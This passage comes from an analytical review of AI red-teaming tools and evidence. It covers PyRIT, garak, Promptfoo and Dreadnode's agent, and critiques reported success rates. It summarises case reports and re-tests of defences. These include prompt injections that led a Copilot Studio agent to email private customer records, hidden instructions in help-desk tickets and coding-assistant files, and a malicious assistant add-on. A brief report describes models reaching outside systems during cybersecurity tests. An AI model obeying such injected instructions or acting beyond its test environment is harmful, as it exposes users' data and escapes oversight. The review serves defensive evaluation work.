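Microsoft also offers PyRIT's attacks through the AI Red Teaming Agent, a service in Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. In April 2025, Microsoft released a first preview that scanned models and applications for harmful content (Microsoft, 2025). The service supplies the opening prompts, applies PyRIT's converters and attacks, scores the replies and reports an attack success rate.

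In November Microsoft (2025) extended the service to agents. One test uses mock tools that return invented emails or documents containing an attack, and checks whether the agent obeys it. Another looks for leaks of sensitive data. Its judge searches for text in a particular format, such as that of an account number, and counts a match even if the agent made the number up. The bank would want to know about both invented numbers and real customers' numbers, but they need different fixes.

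Microsoft's documentation for the service, *AI Red Teaming Agent*, lists support for two kinds of agent hosted in Foundry that use Azure tools. The service excludes agents built elsewhere and tools that operate a browser or a computer. Its tests for data leaks and forbidden actions are in English and last a single turn, so they would miss an attack that takes several turns.

Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a testing framework that extends PyRIT and is designed for engineers who are still building an agent. They write a scenario from their threat model as an ordinary software test, and a failed test can block a release. Microsoft says it optimised PyRIT, by contrast, for security researchers examining a finished system. RAMPART is also meant to help a team reproduce an incident and check that the fix withstands variations on the original attack.

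Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT block releases, because its scores come from language models and can change from run to run. This need not rule out RAMPART's approach, since a test can check something definite, such as whether the agent sent an email to an outside address, and leave the quality of the wording to a slower review. The agent's behaviour may still vary, so a single pass is weak evidence even when the check is exact.

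### garak and Promptfoo

NVIDIA's garak is a vulnerability scanner for language models. Its probes send inputs aimed at particular weaknesses, and its detectors check the replies. In *Red team your AI model with garak*, Aracan (2026) recommends it for the common case of a company that has just released an internal chatbot built on a model with publicly available weights. With Promptfoo, a developer lists the target and the tests in a configuration file. Plug-ins then generate the attacks, and the software grades the replies.

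| | PyRIT | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft | NVIDIA | OpenAI |
| Basic design | Interchangeable parts for building attacks | Probes and detectors | Tests written as configuration |
| Best suited to | A red team that designs its own multi-turn attacks | A broad check of a model for known weaknesses | Repeated tests of an application during development |
| Version | 1.2.1 (December 2026) | 0.17.1 (October 2026) | 0.125.1 (October 2026) |

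The suggested uses largely follow Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compares features but includes no tests of its own. The uses overlap, since PyRIT now has a scanner too and its version 1.0 adopted some of garak's techniques.

All three are open source, so outsiders can inspect the attacks and the scoring. This is useful because OpenAI and Microsoft each own a tool that people use to test that company's own models. It does not help much if a team runs the default tests without looking at them.

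### An agent that plans the tests

In their May 2026 paper, Dheekonda and colleagues make the same complaint about these newer tools as about Counterfit, that a tester still has to write code or configuration, choose among dozens of attacks, interpret the output and start again when an attack fails. Dreadnode's agent, which runs on a language model, takes over most of that work. Given a goal, it chooses the attacks, writes a Python script, runs it and reports the results. The tester can then ask for a different attack or for more attempts where one partly succeeded.

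The agent uses more than 45 attacks, 450 converters (which Dreadnode calls transforms) and 130 judges (scorers). Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or related attacks on language models, but four are for classifiers, including HopSkipJump, so the software does some of what Counterfit does. The paper's reason for combining the two kinds of attack is that both follow the same loop: propose an input, try it on the target, score the result and use the score to improve the next input.

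The complaint about having to write code applies less to Microsoft's tools than to garak or Promptfoo. By November 2025, Foundry had a set-up wizard that required no programming. The Dreadnode agent also chooses the attack and can revise that choice during a conversation with the tester.

The paper demonstrates the agent on Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025. The tester set 68 goals involving harmful content or unfair bias. The agent used three multi-turn or search-based attacks, with four converters in some runs and none in others. Another language model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The test took about three hours, included 674 attacks with 7,727 individual attempts, and required no code from the tester. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 85%.

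### What the 85% counts

The judge classed 401 of the 674 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Including the partial successes raises the rate to 62.5%. Both figures are well below the paper's headline rate of 85%, which the paper does not define.

The 85% figure most likely comes from the number of findings, since the software recorded 573, and 573 divided by 674 is 85%. Of these findings, 421 had a severity of medium or higher, which is exactly the number of jailbreaks and partial successes combined. The other 152 had low severity and appear to have been replies that the judge scored slightly above the minimum but classed as refusals. If so, the 85% includes 152 attacks that most readers would call failures.

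The paper gives rates of 100% for two of the three attacks and 96% for the third. No average of those figures can be as low as 85%, so they must use yet another method of counting. They may show the share of goals that an attack achieved at least once. The 401 jailbreaks are a better starting point for comparing Llama Scout with a model tested elsewhere.

Attacks without a converter had a reported success rate of 80%, while those that used a simple text encoding reached 75%, so disguising a request did not always help. But trying every goal with every attack and converter would take 1,020 runs, and the agent made 674. Unless each converter was tested on a similar mix of goals, part of the gap in success rates may be due to differences in the goals.

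Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The agent can misunderstand a goal or choose a poor attack, automated judges make mistakes, and no fixed catalogue contains every possible attack. The study was also small, and they expect a full exercise to take days. Most importantly, they did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. The paper's title describes a reduction "from weeks to hours", but only the hours were measured, in a run that took three hours.

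The demonstration tests only a language model answering in text, so it offers no evidence that the software works equally well on classifiers or agents with tools. Dreadnode also has a commercial interest in the result, because its agent requires access to the company's platform. By early November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike had announced a deal for Dreadnode but had not completed it, according to Agent Security Index.

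The study does give good evidence for the narrower claim that one person can run several hundred published attacks on a model in an afternoon, without writing code, and find many serious failures. This makes a routine check much less work.

### What automation leaves to people

Microsoft argues that automation widens coverage. Its best example is a test of one of its Copilot assistants. The red team chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the replies with PyRIT in hours instead of weeks. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that automation makes it practical to repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works.

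Testing several thousand prompts in one category, like running a benchmark, reveals nothing about harms that nobody thought to include. Microsoft's figure measures time saved, not additional weaknesses found, so it supports the claim about speed better than the claim about coverage. Faster testing can still improve coverage, because a team that finishes one category in a day has time for others.

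Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by Pearce and Landers, that compared automated and manual attacks on language models. It covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. If the participants chose their own methods, the more skilled may have been more likely to automate, which would explain some of the gap. The challenges also came with set goals, and Microsoft wants people to keep setting the goals themselves.

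Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm, and experts to judge specialised content such as medical advice. Cultural differences raise a similar problem. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. However, a translated prompt still reflects its original writer's idea of what counts as harmful, which may not fit another country.

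In Foundry's test for forbidden actions, the service drafts a list of actions the agent must not take. A person has to confirm the list before the test begins, because the tool cannot make some of these decisions. For example, whether a customer-service agent may issue a refund without approval depends on the company's policy, and the attack success rate is meaningless until someone settles that.

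Microsoft continues to recruit people for this work. Siva Kumar (2026) announced a programme that brings universities, researchers and regional experts into the company's red teaming, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* that the programme includes a network of specialists for niche areas.

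The Dreadnode paper accepts much of this argument. It says people should choose what to test, interpret the findings and decide how much risk is acceptable. The software it describes also lets a person overturn the judge's verdict and then recalculates the totals. The remaining disagreement is about who should choose the attacks. The evidence does not settle this, because it includes no comparison between the agent and experienced testers. For now, a sensible division is to automate the known attacks and spend the time saved on the risks particular to the system.

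Red teamers read a great deal of disturbing material, and Bullwinkel and colleagues want them to have mental-health support and the freedom to step away. Automation can reduce how much they read by having a judge model sort the replies, a benefit that success rates do not measure. Foundry's cloud tests also remove the harmful prompts from the results shown to developers, although an engineer may need them to reproduce a failure.

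### Why the tests need isolation

A successful test attack on an agent can cause the very damage it is meant to check for, such as making a real payment, deleting a file or exposing a customer's data, whereas an attack on a classifier usually produces only a wrong label. Automated tests increase the danger because they try many attacks quickly, often with messages that no person has read beforehand.

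A model may also act outside the test without an attacker directing it to. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real outside systems during cybersecurity tests because of a misconfiguration. The network therefore has to block outside connections, and testers have to check that it does before they start, because telling a model to stay within the exercise is not enough.

Microsoft advises developers to test agents outside production, in an environment with similar resources. Its own service runs agent tests only in the cloud and gives the agent being tested mock tools with made-up data. These tools can return information but cannot yet simulate the effects of an action, such as a transfer that changes an account balance. Microsoft acknowledges that it lacks a completely locked-down test environment, so it limits its attacks to avoid real harm.

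This caution makes the test less realistic. An agent that resists restrained attacks might fail against a less restrained attacker, and one that behaves well with invented records might handle real ones differently. A team can make the test somewhat more realistic by building a fuller copy of the system, with working accounts, messages and files separate from the live ones. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that evaluated PyRIT for testing agents, locates much of the risk in "the gap between what the agent says and what the agent can do", which testers can examine only if the copy lets the agent act.

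The test records also need protection, because PyRIT stores prompts and replies that may include working jailbreaks and leaked data. Rubinlake recommends keeping the records, and the passwords and keys the test uses, in an isolated environment with restricted access. Otherwise an intruder who finds the records gets a list of attacks that work on the company's system.

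## Case reports: exercises against products in use

Case reports can cover the accounts, permissions and logs around a working product, which an isolated copy seldom reproduces. Each report describes one exercise against one product, usually in a few paragraphs. The most instructive comes from Microsoft, whose red team tried in 2020 to disrupt one of the company's own Azure cloud services by exploiting a machine-learning model inside it.

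### The Azure exercise

Users requested containers or virtual machines through the service's web portal. Both are software environments that behave like separate computers but share physical hardware with others. A model decided which physical machine would host each one. Hyrum Anderson, then principal architect of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, described the attack at a conference in early 2021. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* is the fullest published account.

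Someone who requests a virtual machine does not normally see how a model chose its host. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls such systems "invisible" because ordinary users may not learn whether, when or why the system reacted to them. This makes trial and error difficult for an attacker, since closed-box methods rely on an answer to each query.

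The testers started with valid credentials for the service, assuming that a real intruder could steal them by phishing or by trying a password that an employee had reused. Once inside, they found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected it. They used this material to train a stand-in for the allocation model. Anderson called the stand-in a "poor man's" version that probably differed from the real one.

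The testers did not know what logging or monitoring surrounded the real model, so probing it directly might have exposed them. They could try as many requests as they liked on the stand-in, until they found some that would overload one physical machine.

Cloud operators often promise more capacity than a machine has, because most users need only part of what they request. Suppose a machine has 40 processor cores and the model assigns it 15 containers, predicting that each will use two cores, for a total of 30. If five of the containers belong to an attacker and use six cores each, demand rises to 5 × 6 + 10 × 2 = 50 cores, and the other users' programs slow down or stop.

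The testers then logged in to the real service through a different account and submitted the requests they had worked out. An attacker could overload the shared hardware by running demanding programs in the resulting virtual machines, which would deny service to everyone else on it.

### Two versions of the same attack

MITRE's ATLAS entry for the exercise, AML.CS0010, differs from Anderson's account on how much the testers knew about the model. According to ATLAS, they found the model file, copied it out of the network along with the training data, and used both to prepare the attack. That would give them open-box access to the target. Anderson described an approximate copy, which means the testers had only partial knowledge.

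The difference matters to anyone deciding what to protect, because if the testers had the model file, the exercise is little evidence of what an intruder could do after finding only the data. Anderson's description is more specific and is hard to reconcile with the testers having the file. But the ATLAS version comes from the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which credits the report to Anderson's own group, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

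The damage is also uncertain. According to MITRE, the testers tried their requests on the production system and achieved their goal of disrupting the service. Anderson said only that they "could then" cause a denial of service. The cautious reading is that they got the live service to assign too much work to a machine. Neither account gives the number of users affected or the length of any outage.

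### Which failures belonged to the model

Only one step in the chain was a failure of the model. The table separates that step from the others and describes what Counterfit could have contributed, although Microsoft only released it the year after the exercise.

| Step | Weakness | Type | Could Counterfit have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | Stolen or reused password (assumed, not tested) | Account security | No |
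| Read the training data | Permissions that were too broad | Access control | No |
| Build a stand-in model | Data that revealed how the model behaves | Result of the broad permissions | No; Counterfit copies models by querying them |
| Find harmful requests | Allocations that overload a machine | Model | Yes, if the tester first defines an overload as the wrong answer |
| Submit them to the live service | Apparently no independent limit on allocations | System design | No, though it could send the requests |

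AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, labels the exercise as a software vulnerability, an information leak and an adversarial example. Only the last label concerns the model's own behaviour.

Even for the model failure, a person would have had to recognise the danger before Counterfit could help. Counterfit alters one input at a time and checks whether the answer changes, whereas this attack depended on the combined effect of several requests on one machine. A tester who knew this could write a target that simulates the machine and returns "normal" or "overloaded", and Counterfit could then search for requests that change the answer.

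Counterfit would have been more useful in an earlier attack by its author, Will Pearce. Before joining Microsoft, Pearce helped copy a commercial spam filter that revealed its scores in email headers. He explained in *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, a 2021 episode of the Security Unlocked podcast, that the attackers sent a large public collection of emails through the filter, recorded the scores and trained a local model to imitate them. Their code was spread across about 15 files and several services. Counterfit can put that kind of work in one place, but a person still has to notice the scores in the headers.

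In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) concluded more broadly from Microsoft's exercise that access control and permissions remain the most important protection for machine-learning systems. Apruzzese and colleagues likewise observe that red teams often exploit gaps unrelated to a model. Anderson co-wrote their paper, so it is not independent support.

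The Azure chain fits Anderson's claim but does not prove it. Without the readable training data, the testers could not have built this particular stand-in. They might still have found another route, and neither account mentions a second attempt with the data locked. A firm limit on the load per machine might also have stopped the attack, even if every earlier weakness had remained. Anderson recommended protecting the data and the model, and also checking that the model does not over-allocate resources.

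### Two attacks on image models

In February 2020 another Microsoft team attacked a new product for running AI "at the edge", meaning on or near the device that gathers the data. MITRE lists the case, AML.CS0011, as "Microsoft Edge AI Evasion", but it did not involve the Edge web browser.

The product used a model based on a publicly available one. The testers sent queries to the public version and studied its answers. They then built a program that kept altering an image, in ways too small for a person to notice, until the model misclassified it. The product also misclassified the altered image. According to the *Case Studies Page*, the only conventional step was gathering information about the target. AVID (2023) accordingly lists an information leak and an adversarial example for this case, but no software vulnerability.

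Counterfit could have automated most of this exercise. The finding is also useful to other companies that build products on public models, because attackers can practise on the public model even if the company guards its finished product well. But the published accounts don't identify the product or its purpose, so readers can't judge whether a misclassified image would have caused any harm.

MITRE's red team attacked a commercial face-identification service, also in 2020 (AML.CS0012). The team aimed for a targeted misclassification, meaning one particular wrong answer, which is usually harder to achieve than any error at all. They queried the service through a valid account and learned which identities it could recognise. They then gathered public data, trained a stand-in model and used it to design a visual pattern, which they printed and placed in the scene. The service made the intended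 mistake.

A printed pattern has to work despite changes in angle, distance and lighting that don't affect a digital image. The testers therefore used expectation over transformation, a method of searching for a pattern that works well on average across many simulated views. Counterfit could help with digital experiments on the stand-in, but it can't test whether the printed pattern will fool a camera.

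It isn't clear how realistic the physical test was. The *Case Studies Page* describes the pattern as part of the input that the testers sent through the service's programming interface. That input could have been anything from photographs taken in a laboratory to live video of a person walking past. Neither source gives the distance, the lighting or the number of attempts, which would all matter to a building owner who uses face recognition to control entry.

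### Microsoft's record of 100 products

Microsoft's AI Red Team has published a much broader record of its work on more than 100 products. It includes case studies of five operations, three of which show how different the findings can be.

The first exercise tested a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The testers checked whether it would help with illegal activities. It usually refused when they asked in the text prompt, but often complied when the request appeared as writing inside the image. They concluded that the model had too little safety training for images.

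In a second operation, the testers examined an AI application that processed videos and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. By uploading a specially made video, an attacker could make the server send requests to parts of the internal network that outsiders cannot reach. The product team updated the program and ran it in isolation, without network access. The flaw was unrelated to AI, so attacking the model would not have revealed it, but an ordinary scan for outdated software might have.

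The third case was the gender-bias test with the secretary and the boss. It had no attacker, and the prompts did not state anyone's gender.

The testers requested 50 images for each prompt, which is enough for a rough estimate. If 40 showed a male boss, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 67% to 89%. That would be strong evidence of a tilt towards men for that prompt, but it would not apply to prompts about nurses or engineers. Microsoft published sample images from the test but no counts, so readers can see the pattern but not how strong it was.

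In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, concludes from its work that "traditional security exploits still rule". The FFmpeg case is a good example, but Microsoft has not published a count of its findings by type, so outsiders cannot check whether this is true in general.

The team also concluded that smaller models are typically safer, because larger ones follow instructions better, including malicious ones. This explanation is plausible, but the products differed in much more than size, and the team may have spent more time attacking the important ones. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to run the same attacks on models that are otherwise alike.

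Siva Kumar adds that if a Microsoft executive presented a Copilot on stage, the team probably tested it before customers received it. Many of the 100 products were therefore not yet in public use when the team tested them. This is good for customers, but it leaves less evidence of how the products held up once they had real users, data and connections.

### Agents in 2025 and 2026

Many of the newer exercises in ATLAS concern agents. In June 2025 the security company Zenity attacked a customer-service agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for building agents. The agent read incoming email from customers, looked up their history and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. Zenity used prompt injections to learn which data and tools the agent had, and then to make it email private customer records to the attacker.

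Like the Azure attack, this one began with reconnaissance, then obtained data, and then caused harm. The Azure testers needed a login, but Zenity needed only an email address that the agent monitored. The agent already had permission to read the records and send messages, so the attacker didn't have to break into either system.

Zenity had built the agent itself, modelling it on one used by the consultancy McKinsey. The exercise therefore shows that someone could build a vulnerable agent with Microsoft's product, not that McKinsey's agent was vulnerable. Microsoft fixed the problem and Zenity's prompts stopped working, though MITRE warns that other prompts might still work.

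The same month, Cato Networks demonstrated a similar weakness in Jira Service Management, a help-desk product. An outsider submits a support ticket containing hidden instructions, and an employee later uses an AI agent to process it. The agent acts with the employee's permissions, so the instructions can make it do things the outsider could not do directly.

An attack's success may also depend on a person's decision. Backslash Security built a tool for reading web pages and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. A malicious page could then lead the agent to propose a command that would send out files containing passwords and keys. Cursor asks the user before running the command, so the attack succeeds only if the user agrees. Researchers cannot tell from a demonstration how often real users would agree.

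In January 2026, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly came closer to measuring real exposure by finding hundreds of control panels for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant then called ClawdBot, open to the public internet. Some required no login. O'Reilly used these panels to reach credentials for other services and, in at least one case, to gain full control of the container running the assistant.

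O'Reilly then published an add-on with a hidden instruction that made the assistant contact O'Reilly's server. Within eight hours, 16 users had downloaded and run it. The add-on only warned them of the danger, but a criminal's version could have taken over their computers. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the users chose to run the add-on themselves. The test does not show what share of people who saw the add-on ran it, because MITRE's entry does not include how many ignored it. MITRE also mentions no agreement with these users, so the test may not count as red teaming under a definition that requires agreed rules.

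Companies sometimes accept that an attack works but disagree about whether they should fix it. In March 2025 Pillar Security showed that attackers could hide instructions in the files that configure AI coding assistants. Cursor's makers considered this the user's responsibility, while GitHub added a warning about hidden text. Lumia Security showed that an attacker could take login tokens from the memory of the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic and OpenAI closed the reports as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary.

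Anthropic's reason was that the attack was local, meaning the attacker must already be operating on the victim's computer. Such an intruder can do a lot of damage anyway. The companies' position is reasonable if their threat model excludes that intruder, but it is little reassurance to an organisation whose staff share computers.

### What one demonstrated failure proves

A single reproducible failure disproves a claim that no such failure exists. Some companies assume that an internal model is safe because outsiders cannot reach it, which Anderson dismissed as "security by obscurity" in disguise. The Azure exercise is a counterexample, at least for an intruder with a valid login, and thousands of harmless requests to the same service would not weaken it.

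A single failure gives almost no information about how often an attack works. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts. A team that tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the team reports only that the attack worked, a reader cannot distinguish it from one that works every time.

How much this matters depends on the consequences of failed attempts. An attacker who can try thousands of times unnoticed may need only one success. Case reports should therefore include the number of attempts and any limit on them, but the accounts of the Azure, edge-product and face-identification exercises include neither.

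Adding up many case reports does not produce a rate either, because of how organisations select them. The *Case Studies Page* chose cases for their impact on working systems and for variety. It asked contributors to submit attacks that had exploited a vulnerability in a commercial system and that they had permission to share. An exercise that found nothing would not qualify, nor would a serious failure that a company preferred to keep private. Growth in the collection would therefore not show whether AI products were becoming less secure.

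Commercial interests also influence which cases are published. Zenity and Cato Networks sell security products, and dramatic demonstrations help advertise them. Microsoft has a reason to publish flaws that it has already fixed. These incentives make published cases a poor sample of all the tests that companies run, though they do not make the findings false. Microsoft's repair of the Copilot Studio problem is good evidence that Zenity had found a real flaw.

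A report that a model failed can also leave out details that show whether the failure would matter in practice. When the podcast's presenters asked for examples of Counterfit's success, Pearce could think of none in the wild but described a test involving expense fraud. An employee who had spent $20 could change one digit on the receipt and claim $30. Pearce noted that many such systems send a claim to a person if the model's confidence is below, say, 90%. The fraud therefore works only if the model accepts the altered digit with high confidence, or if the person reviewing the claim misses the change.

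Companies have good reason to withhold some of this information, since a full description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Inside a company, testers can give engineers the exact steps, as Microsoft's threat-model scheme requires, so the engineers can repeat the attack. Outsiders usually have to rely on a summary. The *Case Studies Page* lists the "Source" for all three 2020 exercises as "None".

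## Controlled experiments: how the result depends on the attack chosen

Case reports rarely give the number of attempts, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercises they describe. In a controlled experiment, researchers try different attacks on the same target and count how often each succeeds. The results matter to users of Counterfit, garak or PyRIT, because a system that withstands every attack in a tool's library may still fail against an attacker who has studied its defence.

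Many papers call an attack adaptive if it revises its input after each answer from the target, even if nobody designed it around the defence. HopSkipJump revises its input in this way, but its method stays the same whatever the defence. A fixed attack on a language model is a text that somebody wrote in advance, so it does not change in response to the target's answers.

### Two re-tests of image classifiers

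Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed that their classifiers could withstand an attacker with open-box access. Seven of the defences disrupted the gradient that the usual attacks follow, so those attacks got stuck. Small changes that fooled the classifier still existed, and new attacks found them. The researchers defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while keeping to the developers' own limits on the attacker. Classifiers with the six completely defeated defences identified at most 9% of the altered images correctly.

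The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples. One of these classifiers got 47% of the altered images right, which was consistent with its developers' claims. The study's count excludes three defences from the conference, two with mathematical guarantees and one whose developers claimed only closed-box security.

By 2020 nearly all developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks of their own. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13. Most added no robustness. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the developers' attempts, but no single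 attack would have beaten all 13 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

This count is credible because the researchers chose the defences before they knew the results and published their code. All but one group of developers also acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group did not reply.

Progress since then has been limited. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), training on adversarial examples remains effective, but it works poorly for large models and does not protect against other kinds of attack. Mathematical guarantees typically cover only changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

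### The agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a similar comparison for agents, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is the institute's term for a prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful. The tested agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models.

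The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and comes across text containing an attacker's instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of the workspace scenarios. Staff from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks using some of the workspace tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

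The testers had held back those tasks, so the jump cannot be due to tailoring the attacks to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three environments. The model is now two years old, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about today's agents. The comparison is still useful because a team that ran only the existing attacks would have recorded 11% for a model that failed 81% of the time under the new ones.

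In another experiment, the testers tried to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. This average gives equal weight to very different harms. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to download and run a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. CAISI therefore recommends reporting the results for each task separately.

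### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest re-test, which covers 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some filter its inputs or outputs, and two use a hidden check to detect an injection. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but the paper reports rates above 90% against most of the 12.

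The researchers tested eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. They first ran the fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo, then an automated search that revised its attempts based on the agent's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The table shows the success rates for seven of these defences on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
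|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a version of the Llama 3.3 model that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. The attack success rate against it rose from 5% to 96%. The other four defences failed in different tests, with attack success rates as high as 100%.

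The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A developer could add any of these defences to that model, run the fixed attack and report a perfect score, even though the defence contributed nothing to it.

Some defences did help. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the search's results can vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues say that prompt-based defences do not improve on an undefended model, which fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini ones. Defences can also slow an attacker down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, which few companies would accept.

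The clearest evidence on what an attacker gains by studying a defence comes from tests of MELON on Llama 3.3. The fixed attack succeeded in 23% of scenarios. A search with no information about MELON succeeded in 76%, and one with full knowledge of its design succeeded in 95%. In this case, most of the increase came from searching and the rest from knowing the defence.

The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. These results weaken the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated,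 but automated testing alone can still miss attacks that people find.

Most individual submissions failed. When MELON protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. A company worried about casual attackers might find that drop worthwhile. But with PromptGuard, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have made the attack easier, so the rise may be due to differences in who took part or what they tried. Such differences could also distort the MELON comparison.

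Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because the tests differed. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. That design suits only some tasks, but because it was not tested, the 12 failures are not evidence against every kind of defence.

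### Results from 2026

Carlini worked on all three re-tests of published defences and Tramèr on two, so results from other teams are valuable. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) includes tests of PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Fixed attacks rarely succeeded, but attacks that learned from the agent's behaviour succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is well below most of the rates in the 2025 study, though the model and attacks differed.

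*AutoDojo* (2026) calls a low success rate for a fixed attack "cheaply earned". On Claude Haiku 4.5 without any added defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so every defence tested on that model appeared to work. New attacks succeeded at a substantial rate against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed attack. In a few cases, mainly with weak defences, the new attacks did worse than the fixed one, partly because the experiment required them to differ from it. Testers therefore need to run both fixed and new attacks.

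Changing the test scenarios can affect the result as much as changing the attack. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, each aimed at getting a model to reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The set-up that held used ordinary program code outside the model to check each reply before the user saw it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. The result is encouraging but applies to a narrow problem, because searching for a known password is much easier to program than recognising every harmful action an agent might take.

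Newer models are more resistant, though attackers still succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in autumn 2026. It resisted 87% of attacks with a limit of 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. The model and the kind of attack were the same in both cases, so a report that omits the budget could make the system look much safer than it is.

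The same paper compares its attack with an existing one on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The existing attack succeeded in two and the new one in six, using at most 25 queries per scenario. These numbers are too small to show that the new attack is better. The paper also notes that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare against because few researchers have released versions that others can run.

### When the attack is at fault

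An attack can fail because the tester's software is weak or badly set up. Counterfit relies on the ART library for many of its attacks, so the quality of ART's code affects what a Counterfit scan can find. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attack implementations on nine image classifiers. They score each implementation by how close it comes to the best result from any tested attack. One attack, APGD, scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART.

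The original paper, *AttackBench* (2024), traces much of this gap to a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while AdvLib starts from one. Both had the same number of queries, so ART's version used up its queries before it had looked for smaller changes. With more queries, the gap might shrink. The study also found coding errors in several libraries, including some that made attacks crash under certain conditions. It covered open-box attacks and did not test Counterfit, so it does not show how many weaknesses a Counterfit scan would miss.

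Athalye and colleagues suggest checks for a faulty test. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the whole picture. Open-box attacks should do at least as well as closed-box ones, since the attacker knows more about the model. If either check fails, the tester should repair the attack before calling the model robust.

*RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and tests it with an adaptive attack. The attack failed, but it never received a signal that would have helped it improve. The paper therefore says the failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against fixed attacks.

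### Do the testing tools agree?

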